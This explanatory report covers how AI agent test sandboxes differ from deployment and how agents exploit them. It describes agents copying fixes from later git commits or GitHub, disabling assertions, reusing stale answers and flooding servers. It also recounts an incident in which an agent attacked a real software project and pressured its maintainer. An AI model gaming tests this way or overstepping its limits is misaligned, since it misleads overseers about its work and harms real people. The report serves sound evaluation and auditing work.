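# How simplified test environments let AI agents take shortcuts that real use would not allow

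## What an agent sandbox contains and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell in which it types commands, a web browser, or an API (an interface through which one program uses another). Companies use agents to repair software, book travel and answer customers. Developers call this deployment, meaning use with real users, systems and consequences. They test an agent beforehand in a sandbox to find out how it will perform. A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files, network and tools, and sometimes simulated people.

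A sandbox is always simpler than the setting it stands in for. Many of its omissions are harmless, but some let an agent score well without doing the task, using methods that would be impossible or useless in deployment.

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security, where a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can access. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses it more broadly, for a controlled environment with ways to isolate a system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence of what happened. An environment can isolate an agent well enough to keep its mistakes from spreading and still provide poor evidence, such as scores that are a poor guide to how the agent will perform in deployment.

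### One bug-fixing task from start to score

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, has all the usual parts of an agent sandbox. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built each task from a repair that somebody had already made. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

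The sandbox for one task is a container, an isolated package of files and programs that runs on a larger machine. According to SWE-bench, it holds the project as it stood just before the repair. The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the code, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. A typical agent searches for the faulty function, writes a short script to reproduce the bug, edits a file and runs some tests of its own. The harness is the software that starts the sandbox, relays the agent's commands and their results, and collects the outcome. The agent's trajectory is the full record of messages, actions and results.

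The SWE-bench harness collects a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The sample patch in the benchmark's *Evaluation Guide* changes one line of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, so that a function catches one more type of error. The harness applies the patch to the project in a container, runs the tests and writes a report.

The grader then turns the test results into a score. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a task as resolved only if the agent's patched codebase passes every test in two sets. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original codebase and must pass after the patch, which confirms the repair. The other tests pass on the original codebase and must still pass, which confirms that the patch broke nothing. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass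 tests, so the other 60% have only one test to check whether the bug is gone. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the old behaviour still works.

In deployment, the patch would have to pass a maintainer's review as well as tests. The maintainer might ask for a cleaner version or reject it, and users would later run it on inputs that nobody had foreseen. Unlike an open bug, the task also has an answer that someone has already written and published.

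How much these differences matter depends on what the agent can do. In the original 2023 experiments, a retrieval program selected some files and the model replied with a patch. The model had no shell and could not explore the environment. Today's agents can do both, and *Background* on cheating in evaluations (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute, points out that the ability to run code gives agents many unintended ways to complete a task.

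Web and tool-use sandboxes have the same parts, though the grader checks different things. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome to grade is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also distinguishes the harness that runs the test from the software that wraps a model and makes it an agent. Because this wrapper is part of the agent, a score measures the model and the wrapper together.

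### Why builders simplify

Repeatability is the most pressing reason to test agents in a sandbox, especially for web tasks. Two well-known test sets, Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, send agents to live websites. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 rebuilt sites that run offline, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks obsolete. A low score may therefore have little to do with the agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, has its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and keep histories that nobody can reset.

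Builders also use sandboxes to save money and time. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *DynSTEER* that a single pass through an agent benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. Builders want many passes, since an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and a copy that resets in moments makes this feasible. Anthropic lists being able to run tests on every code change as one advantage of automated testing.

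A fair comparison requires every agent to start from the same state, with no traces of earlier attempts. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

Sandboxes also protect outsiders from harm. An agent under test may delete the wrong folder or pay the wrong bill, but in a sandbox the folder is a copy and the bank is simulated. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists as a benefit of simulation that agents can explore safely where real side effects would be unacceptable. These are good reasons to use a sandbox, and each step back towards realism loses some of these benefits.

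### Four places where a sandbox can differ from deployment

Roboticists faced this problem long before language model developers did, because a robot that walks in a simulator often falls over on a real floor. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the roboticists' scheme to AI agents. It is based on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting in steps. At each step, the agent observes something and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A sandbox can differ from deployment in each of these four parts, and any difference that makes it simpler, cleaner or more permissive is a simplification.

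**Observation** is what the agent sees. Test instructions tend to be in tidy English, while real users make typos and write in many languages. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions changed from English to Chinese. A common mistake was copying Chinese words into fields where the tool expected English. A sandbox can also show an agent too much, such as a file with the expected answers.

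**Action** is what the agent can do. A test may offer a short list of clearly distinct tools, whereas a real company has dozens that overlap. A sandbox can also grant powers that no employer would. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a design in which the agent has write access to the benchmark's own test files. The agent could pass by replacing a test with a statement that is always true.

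**Transition** is how the environment responds. Tool-use sandboxes often rely on mocks, which imitate the interface and some of the behaviour of real services. A mock usually answers at once and without error, whereas real services can time out or return incomplete replies. A sandbox can also be too regular. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to write one robust program for CoreWars, a game where small programs fight over a computer's memory. The test ran each opponent for 100 rounds in a row and kept the program's stored data between rounds, so the agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, counted the wins and stayed with the better one. This method would fail if the opponent changed or the stored data were wiped. Human players write such programs too, so this is a borderline case of a shortcut.

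**Reward** is what counts as success. Users care about delay, cost and side effects, but a grader that records only pass or fail measures none of them. A grader may also check too little of the result. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the points along the way, a driving route can earn credit.

Liu and colleagues mostly consider conditions that make deployment harsher, such as noise, confusing tools and failed calls. An auditor looking for shortcuts has to check the same four places for anything the sandbox provides or allows that real use would not.

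### The gap as a formula

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap between simulation and reality as a difference of two scores, and Liu and colleagues adopt the definition for language-model agents:

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing the next action from what it has seen so far, and ψ is a measure of performance, such as the share of tasks completed. The subscript s marks the score in simulation (the sandbox), and r marks the score in reality (deployment).

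In a hypothetical example, an agent passes 150 of 200 tasks in a sandbox, so ψₛ = 0.75. It completes 100 of 200 comparable tasks in deployment, so ψᵣ = 0.50. The gap is G = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

Da and colleagues require the same measure to be applied in the same way in the sandbox and in real use. This is hard to do for agents. A live bug comes without hidden tests to check the fix, and a customer's satisfaction can't be read from a database row. In practice, the sandbox score ψₛ is known exactly, while the real-use score ψᵣ is an estimate, often a rough one.

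A test can also underestimate how well an agent would do in real use. In the original OSWorld, changes to live websites broke the grader's checks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that this caused the benchmark's Chrome section to underestimate performance by 28%. A simpler environment with unchanging websites would have given a more accurate score.

### Easier work and avoided work

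One reason an agent can score higher in a sandbox than in deployment is that the sandbox is easier. The agent does the work without taking shortcuts, but its score overstates how well it will perform in deployment.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for tool use. It took 199 clean test cases and disturbed them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure in real software or on published research. For one group of disturbances, the harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and returned an error, such as a timeout. An agent that tried again with the right tool got full credit. Across 21 models, these errors cut accuracy by roughly 30%. Misleading tool names and descriptions of cost or speed cut it by roughly 40%, while typing errors and rewordings cut it by less than 5%. These figures are not estimates of G, because the harness made the first call fail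 every time and real services fail only occasionally. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. None of them had cheated on the clean cases, which never required them to recover from a failure.

Sometimes a sandbox lets an agent score without using the ability the task should measure. This kind of shortcut is called an exploit. If it would be impossible or worthless in deployment, it is a sandbox-made exploit.

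In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents with file tools analysed contracts in workspaces that still held the results of earlier evaluations. Runs that used those results scored 47 out of 47, while the same skill scored 68.1% in a sandbox without the old files. The agents also had no tools in the clean sandbox, which may explain part of the drop. But one agent had written in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly, and the perfect runs passed a case that no honest agent could pass.

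Exploits can be far rarer than that. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched records of past agent runs for successes achieved by cheating. They found them in 0.1% to 4.8% of the records, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and call these figures lower bounds. They count a run as cheating when it exploits a difference between what a task should measure and how its builders implemented it. The model doesn't have to know that it is breaking a rule, because, as NIST explains, the score is misleading either way.

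The gap in the invented example can be split the same way. Suppose that 30 of the 150 passes came from an exploit. The builder removes the exploit and runs the agent again. It passes 130 tasks, because it can solve 10 of those 30 without it. Of the 50-task gap between sandbox and deployment, 20 tasks are then due to the exploit and 30 to easier conditions. These contribute 0.10 and 0.15 to G.

Easier test conditions raise the scores of all agents, though unevenly, and the agents still do real work to get them. An exploit raises the scores of only the agents that find it and are willing to use it, so a worse agent can rank above a better one.

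Such openings are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated audit of 10 popular agent benchmarks that found 219 flaws and produced 10 working exploits. The table lists typical simplifications and what an agent can gain from each. Mocks that never fail only make honest work easier, but the other simplifications can let an agent avoid doing the work.

| Sandbox | Simplification | Place | What the agent can gain | Basis |
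|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Later versions of the project stay within reach | Observation | Copies the finished repair | Hamin and Edelman |
| Coding | Version history from earlier attempts remains | Observation | Reads what earlier attempts did | Anthropic |
| Coding | The agent can write to the test files | Action | Replaces a test with one that always passes | *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* |
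| Coding | Fixed tests stand in for a reviewer | Reward | Writes code that suits only the tests | Hamin and Edelman |
| Web | A cloned site has few plausible wrong choices | Observation | Finds the right item with little searching | *WebHarbor* |
| Web | Files, APIs or browser storage lie open | Action | Sets the final state without using the site | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Web | The grader checks part of the final state | Reward | Gets credit for a wrong result | *OSWorld 2.0* |
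| Web | The grader accepts an empty reply on some tasks | Reward | Passes by doing nothing | *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* |
| Tool use | Old results remain in the workspace | Observation | Copies the expected answer | *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* |
| Tool use | Mocks never fail | Transition | Succeeds without handling errors | Zhou and colleagues |
| Tool use | Calls cost neither time nor money | Reward | Tries every tool until one works | Liu and colleagues |
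| Tool use | A program with set knowledge plays the user | Transition | Asks again and again without annoying anyone | *OSWorld 2.0* |

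## Deciding whether an exploit depends on the sandbox

Some exploits stop working once the agent leaves the sandbox, so the only damage is a misleading score. Others would work just as well on real users. The score looks the same in both cases, so an auditor who finds a suspicious pass in a trajectory has to work out what the same action would do in deployment.

### The procedure

The first step is to describe the action concretely, as in "The agent downloaded the current release of the library and copied the corrected function." "The agent cheated" is not a usable description because it assumes the conclusion.

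The second step is to identify the simplification that lets the action pass the test. Asking what would have to change for the action to stop passing can help. For the copied function, the simplification is that a repair already exists and the agent can access it.

The third step is to restore the feature of deployment that the sandbox lacks. Often it is enough to imagine that nobody has fixed the bug yet. If it is still unclear whether the exploit depends on the sandbox, the builder can change the sandbox and run the agent again. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a coding agent passed 65% of trials when it could reach the network and the project's version history. When it could reach neither, it passed 50%, and no run copied a fix.

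The auditor then asks three questions about the restored setting, and stops at the first "no":

1. Could the agent perform the action there?
2. Would the result pass for success?
3. Would the user accept it if they saw how the agent got it?

| Could the agent do it? | Would it pass? | Would the user accept it? | Outcome | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Impossible | Sandbox-made exploit |
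| Yes | No | – | Possible but worthless | Sandbox-made exploit |
| Yes | Yes | No | Successful but wrong | Carried-over exploit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Proper | Legitimate shortcut |

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications through publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs). *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes tasks in which the agent had to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a visit, and agents built on GPT-4o visited it themselves over the sandbox's internal network. An outside attacker could not do this in deployment, because they would have no connection to that network.

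Other CVE-Bench tasks asked the agent to extract data from a database by making it pause and timing its replies. The grader only checked the database's log for a pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. A real attacker could send the same query but would learn nothing from it. After the builders fixed both flaws, success rates fell by up to 10% on the server tasks and by up to 32.5% on the database tasks.

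A carried-over exploit would also work in deployment and pass for success, though the user would object. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty systems, gives the example of an agent that deliberately uses a temporary recovery instead of a lasting fix. An engineer who sees the service running again may well close the case, and the fault returns later. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent found a way to run its own code where the grader was running. That exploit is sandbox-made, because deployment has no grader to break into.

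A legitimate shortcut is one that would be acceptable in deployment but interferes with what a particular test is meant to measure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mentions agents that solved code-breaking puzzles using FactorDB, an online database of numbers and their factors. CAISI counts this as legitimate, and a human code-breaker would use the database too. It would be a problem only in a test of whether the agent can factor numbers itself.

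### Four cases from CAISI's review

For CAISI's review of its past tests, Hamin and Edelman defined cheating as any use of the gap between a task's purpose and its implementation, and divided it into two categories. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automated scoring to score well without doing the intended task.

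According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three reviewer models read each trajectory along with the intended solution and examples of what to look for. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections whose average rating was at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case. The rates below are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

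| Benchmark | What the agent did | CAISI's category | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Commented out assertions to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

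**Published flags.** Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. Each hides a secret string, called the flag, and competitors have published solutions to many of them. In one trajectory, GPT-5 downloaded published solutions and searched them for text in the flag's format. This shortcut works only because the puzzles are old and their answers are public. A security tester couldn't use it on a live system, because nobody has published that system's secrets.

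CAISI gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, so that they could install software packages. OpenAI's o3 used the connection to fetch the latest version of the function it was supposed to repair. CAISI points out that an agent fixing a bug that was still open would have no later solution to copy.

An assertion is a line of code that stops a program when some condition does not hold. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug in which an assertion failed because certain keys and values overlapped. The suggested fix was to remove the duplicates. The agent instead commented out the assertion so that it never ran, and the patch passed the tests. This sandbox is simplified in that fixed tests check the patch instead of a reviewer. The agent could submit the same patch in deployment, but whether it would be accepted depends on who checks it.

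One CVE-Bench task asked for a specially formatted request that would use a known flaw to send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only that the server was down. In deployment, a security tester could do the same to a server without flood protection, and the client might take the outage as proof of the flaw. The client would object on learning how the tester caused it, because almost any unprotected server fails under a flood, whether or not it has the flaw. This is a carried-over exploit, though it would not work on a server that filters such traffic.

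CAISI's categories describe how the agent got its score, so they do not determine what would happen in deployment. The description of solution contamination comes close, since it refers to information that would be unavailable in the realistic setting. The description of grader gaming has no such condition, and an exploit in that category may or may not depend on the sandbox.

The exploits were also spread unevenly across models and tasks, which the overall percentages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, five models attempted 498 tasks once each, for 2,490 trajectories in total. CAISI found two successful lookups of newer code (0.08%) and five patches that suited only the tests (0.2%). But o3 made both lookups and o4-mini wrote all five patches, so the rates for those two models were 0.4% and 1.0%. On CVE-Bench, the exploits clustered by task, with several models finding the same openings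 in a few of the 15 tasks. Auditors need figures for each agent and each task, because an overall average can make a serious fault look negligible. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would find such openings.

### Which deployment, and who checks

The same trajectory can get different verdicts for different deployments. A company that still supports an old release of a library may want an agent to backport a fix, which means adapting it from the newest version to the old one. Copying newer code is then what the user asked for. An auditor should therefore write down the intended deployment before answering the three questions, and be specific, because "real software work" is too vague to answer them.

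The third question is whether the action serves the user, regardless of ethics or law. This matters in security tests, where the user may be a criminal. If a test is meant to predict what an attacker could achieve with the agent's help, the action should be judged by the attacker's aims. An attacker who wants a server offline would be happy with a flood of random data, so flooding the server is proper in the procedure's narrow sense, though it doesn't show how well the agent can exploit the flaw in question.

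CAISI faced a similar question when it revised its instructions for CVE-Bench. The old prompt limited agents to the information and files provided. But CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, since human researchers often do. In the new prompt, CAISI permits this but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code. It also warns agents that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. CAISI notes that a rule that is too strict can hide what an agent would achieve in a realistic setting.

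The amount of human review matters just as much. The disabled assertion is a carried-over exploit if a team accepts every patch that passes its automated tests, but it is sandbox-made if an engineer reads every change carefully and so rejects the patch. Many teams fall between these two, so a plain yes or no to the second question can be misleading.

One way to decide whether an exploit depends on the sandbox is to estimate how often it would work in real use. Suppose an agent disables a check in 20 passing runs. The auditor shows the patches to engineers, who review them as they would at work and reject 15. About three quarters of these passes would then be worthless in deployment, and the rest would carry over. The estimate holds only for that level of review. If the team later cuts back on human review, more of the exploits will carry over even though the agent has not changed.

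### What an exploit says about the agent

An exploit that depends on the sandbox can't happen in deployment, but it may still reveal a tendency to take routes the user did not intend. Closing the opening and correcting the score would fix the faulty measurement, but the agent would still take this tendency into deployment, where it will meet other openings. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) draws the underlying distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to choose.

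CAISI's definition leaves aside what the model understood, which suits the measurement view but is also compatible with the other view. NIST treats a model's willingness to break the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that matters in real use.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, taken to reach a goal by a route the task should not permit. This definition includes failed attempts, and UK AISI detected attempts by every model it tested.

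The definition changes what an auditor counts. CAISI saw many more attempts than successes. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited tests that the harness restores before grading. These attempts didn't affect any scores, so an auditor who cares only about measurement can ignore them. But an edited test is equally informative about the agent's disposition whether or not the harness later restores it.

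#### Evidence for a disposition

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested the tendency directly. They gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the score on a public test and failed on a hidden one. In one task, the agent had to predict a number y for records that came from various entities, such as users or devices:

y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here x is a list of 50 measurements, and β holds the weights that link them to y. An agent can learn these weights honestly. The term bₑ is an offset specific to entity e, and the measurements contain no information about it. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could get an entity's offset by averaging its known values. The hidden test had only new entities, which had no known values to average.

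Predicting customers' spending from their past spending is a possible but worthless shortcut if the deployment involves new customers. But a shop that wants to predict the spending of its existing customers should use this method.

Across all three tasks, judge models classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. Half the runs included a warning against such shortcuts, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in the large majority of the runs that both judges flagged. These results are hard to explain by misunderstanding alone. However, the same agents sometimes did not take the shortcut on tasks with the same structure, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that they measured a tendency that developers might be able to change, not a fixed trait.

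An agent can exploit a test without recognising it as artificial, though in some cases it might do so only because it recognises this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the system prompt mentions neither evaluation nor oversight, and agents come across openings such as a stray data file while exploring the workspace for the task.

Incidents in 2026 provided evidence from outside the sandbox. In July, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a flag to find in a simulated network, with internet access. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the agent went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and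 organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the agent continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

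They advise treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the agent says that its surroundings are simulated. Agents have said the same of real systems, so the remark does not show that they would behave differently outside a simulation. This weakens the excuse that an agent was only playing along with a test. But it does not show that every sandbox exploit is a warning of a cyberattack, because the investigation covered security exercises in which the agent had orders to break into something.

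#### Why the evidence gives no deployment rate

Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion from four similar incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected agents to the internet during security tests. When it recreated one of them in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore hesitates to extend the results to real systems. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to infer from a simulation how an agent would behave in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an agent may behave worse than it would in reality if it recognises a simulation, or better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

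Exploit rates also depend on what the test offers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tasks and agent set-ups, and asks evaluators to report whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole. UK AISI itself had earlier criticised tests for scheming, meaning secret misbehaviour by a model. Its report objected that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken*.

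*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared predictions with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble predicted the direction of change correctly in 54% of cases. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model did so in 92%. The comparison covered forbidden content, so it is only indirect evidence about exploits.

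The same work did track one exploit, called "calculator hacking". For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A test can therefore detect a behaviour and still underestimate its frequency by a factor of about 20.

#### What each side can infer

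If an agent passes a test using an exploit that exists only because of the sandbox, the pass is not evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. The agent may still have that ability, but only another run with the exploit removed will show it. The agent also isn't necessarily safe just because it can't take this particular action in deployment.

Someone interested in the agent's disposition can infer from an exploit that the agent sometimes takes an unintended route under the instructions it had. How strongly the exploit suggests a willingness to break rules depends on those instructions. CAISI's earlier Cybench prompt did not forbid looking up flags, so searching for one is weak evidence of that willingness. The disabled assertion is stronger evidence because the issue described the proper repair, and an exploit that breaks an explicit rule is stronger still.

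None of these cases measures how often agents would use exploits in deployment. A builder who wants to study an agent's tendency to use them can set up a separate test with a weakness that real users' systems also have, state a clear rule against using it, and compare runs with and without the rule. The results should not count toward the ability score.

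## Coding sandboxes: answers left within reach

The tasks in SWE-bench and its successors come from fixes that projects accepted long ago, so each task's solution already exists, which is not the case in new work. An agent with a shell may find that solution in the project's own records, on the public web, in a newer release of the software, or on a page that reproduces the benchmark.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks than SWE-bench Verified and makes 731 of them public. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of the rise may come from agents getting better at finding answers left in the sandbox.

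### Later commits in the repository

Most software projects use Git, a program that records each change as a commit and stores the commits in a hidden folder named .git inside the project. When the builder of a test environment resets a project to an old commit, Git changes the visible files but keeps the later commits in that folder. Branches and tags, which are names that point to commits, may still lead to the later ones, and a single command can search them all.

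*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reproduces a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a bug in Django, a web framework. The agent searched the repository's history, found a commit that fixed the same bug, and noted that the fix was "not yet in this codebase". It then wrote the identical patch, including the explanatory comments.

This flaw inflated a score published in January 2026, when the Chinese lab IQuestLab released its coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 and reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the model copied the fix from the commit history in roughly a quarter of its correct answers. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026) explains that the lab had used outdated container images, the templates from which a harness starts its containers. The lab repeated the test in the official environment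 and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 points, but the score fell by only 5.2 points. If both figures are right, the model could solve most of the copied tasks without the history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, isolated this channel on SWE-bench Pro. They turned off internet access and ran each model in two versions of the containers. Both versions had the same working files, but one had no commits or branches later than the task's starting point. A comparison like this, which keeps the agent and tasks the same and removes one simplification, is a paired run.

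| Model | Score with later commits (%) | Score without them (%) | Difference (points) | Tasks passed after opening the fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

None of the other eight commercial models in the comparison changed by much more than a point. The last column counts only runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit that contains the fix. It excludes runs in which the agent saw the same lines in a full log, a comparison with another branch or a neighbouring commit, so it is a lower bound on exposure. However, an agent that opens the fix may not have needed it. GPT-5.4 opened it on 5.3% of tasks but lost only 3.3 points when the fix was unavailable.

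The prompt can greatly affect how much an agent uses later commits. Gupta and colleagues also tested four open-weight Qwen models with an added instruction to read a file's history before editing it and to search all commits for the names in the task. With the default prompt, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% with the later commits present and 49.7% without them, so it seemed to make little use of them. With the added instruction and the later commits present, it scored 66.8%. Some of that gain may come from older commits, which a developer would also have, but a builder who tested only the default prompt would have missed a serious flaw in the sandbox. Another model, Qwen3-Coder Next, lost 14.4 points when the later commits were removed, even without the added instruction.

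An auditor needs to check a commit's date before calling its use an exploit. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair bluemonday, a package that strips dangerous code from web pages. The bug report hinted that a later change had brought back an old fault. The agent looked for the original fix, found a commit with the right change and followed it almost line for line. The paper classes this as leakage, but the agent called what it copied "the fix pattern used before", which suggests that the commit was older than the bug. If so, a maintainer could have done the same, and the shortcut was legitimate.

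### The merged fix on the public web

Later commits removed from the sandbox are still on GitHub, where many projects keep their code and discuss changes. In an example from *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to add a new module to Ansible, a tool for managing computers and networks. It found the published change on GitHub, fetched the commit by its ID and wrote the finished module into the project. The file's digital fingerprint matched that of the published version, and the result passed all three fail-to-pass tests.

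Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, found the same behavior on a large scale. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* shows Claude Opus 4.8 working on a task from the Apache Druid database. The agent asked GitHub's API which files the accepted pull request had changed, and the reply to that request also includes the changed lines.

A benchmark built from a company's own code can have this weakness too. Superconductor, which builds such benchmarks for its customers, made one from 10 accepted pull requests in its own codebase. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) reports the company's audit of 339 runs by 38 combinations of model and settings. In 49 runs, the agent retrieved the accepted solution. It reused the code directly in 32 of them and relied on it while writing its own version in the other 17. Twelve of the 49 runs involved GitHub's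 command-line tool, API or search. Keeping code private doesn't prevent such retrieval if the sandbox gives the agent the team's own access to GitHub.

### Newer releases and benchmark mirrors

Developers install software from public package registries, which usually offer every release of a package, including those that came out after the fix, often with source code. CAISI saw o3 install a newer release to read the fixed code. This shortcut is hard to block because an agent may need the same registry to install the project's other required packages.

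As with commits, reading another release of a library is a shortcut only if the release dates from after the repair, since a developer can consult older releases at any time. In a run on SWE-bench Verified, an agent tried and failed to download version 4.3 of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read the function it had to repair. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, presents this as an attempt to find the reference solution. But the agent had written that it wanted a much older version, from before the recent changes.

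Online copies of a benchmark have no equivalent in real use. Jain reports that one agent found a web page with a copy of SWE-bench, including the hidden tests and the reference solution, known as the gold patch. Another agent got hold of hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into the code. Because it knew what the tests would look for, it did not need to copy a real repair.

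Sometimes a sandbox contains no answer but reveals that one exists. Jain's example is a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system, but that copy worked correctly because the builders had made the container image after the bug was fixed. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. A builder who has blocked access to the repository's history can still make this mistake by installing current tools alongside old code.

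### Cursor's audit and its paired scores

Cursor's study covers all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. For each task, an auditing agent read the problem statement and the full trajectory of Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. Without seeing whether the run had passed, the auditor judged whether Opus had retrieved the known answer or worked it out.

In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix nearly word for word. Jain calls this upstream lookup. In 9%, the agent took the fix from the bundled Git history. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

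Jain then reran several agents in a stricter harness that sealed the history and restricted network access. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro and for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

| Benchmark | Agent | Standard harness (%) | Strict harness (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
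| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | – | – | Under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
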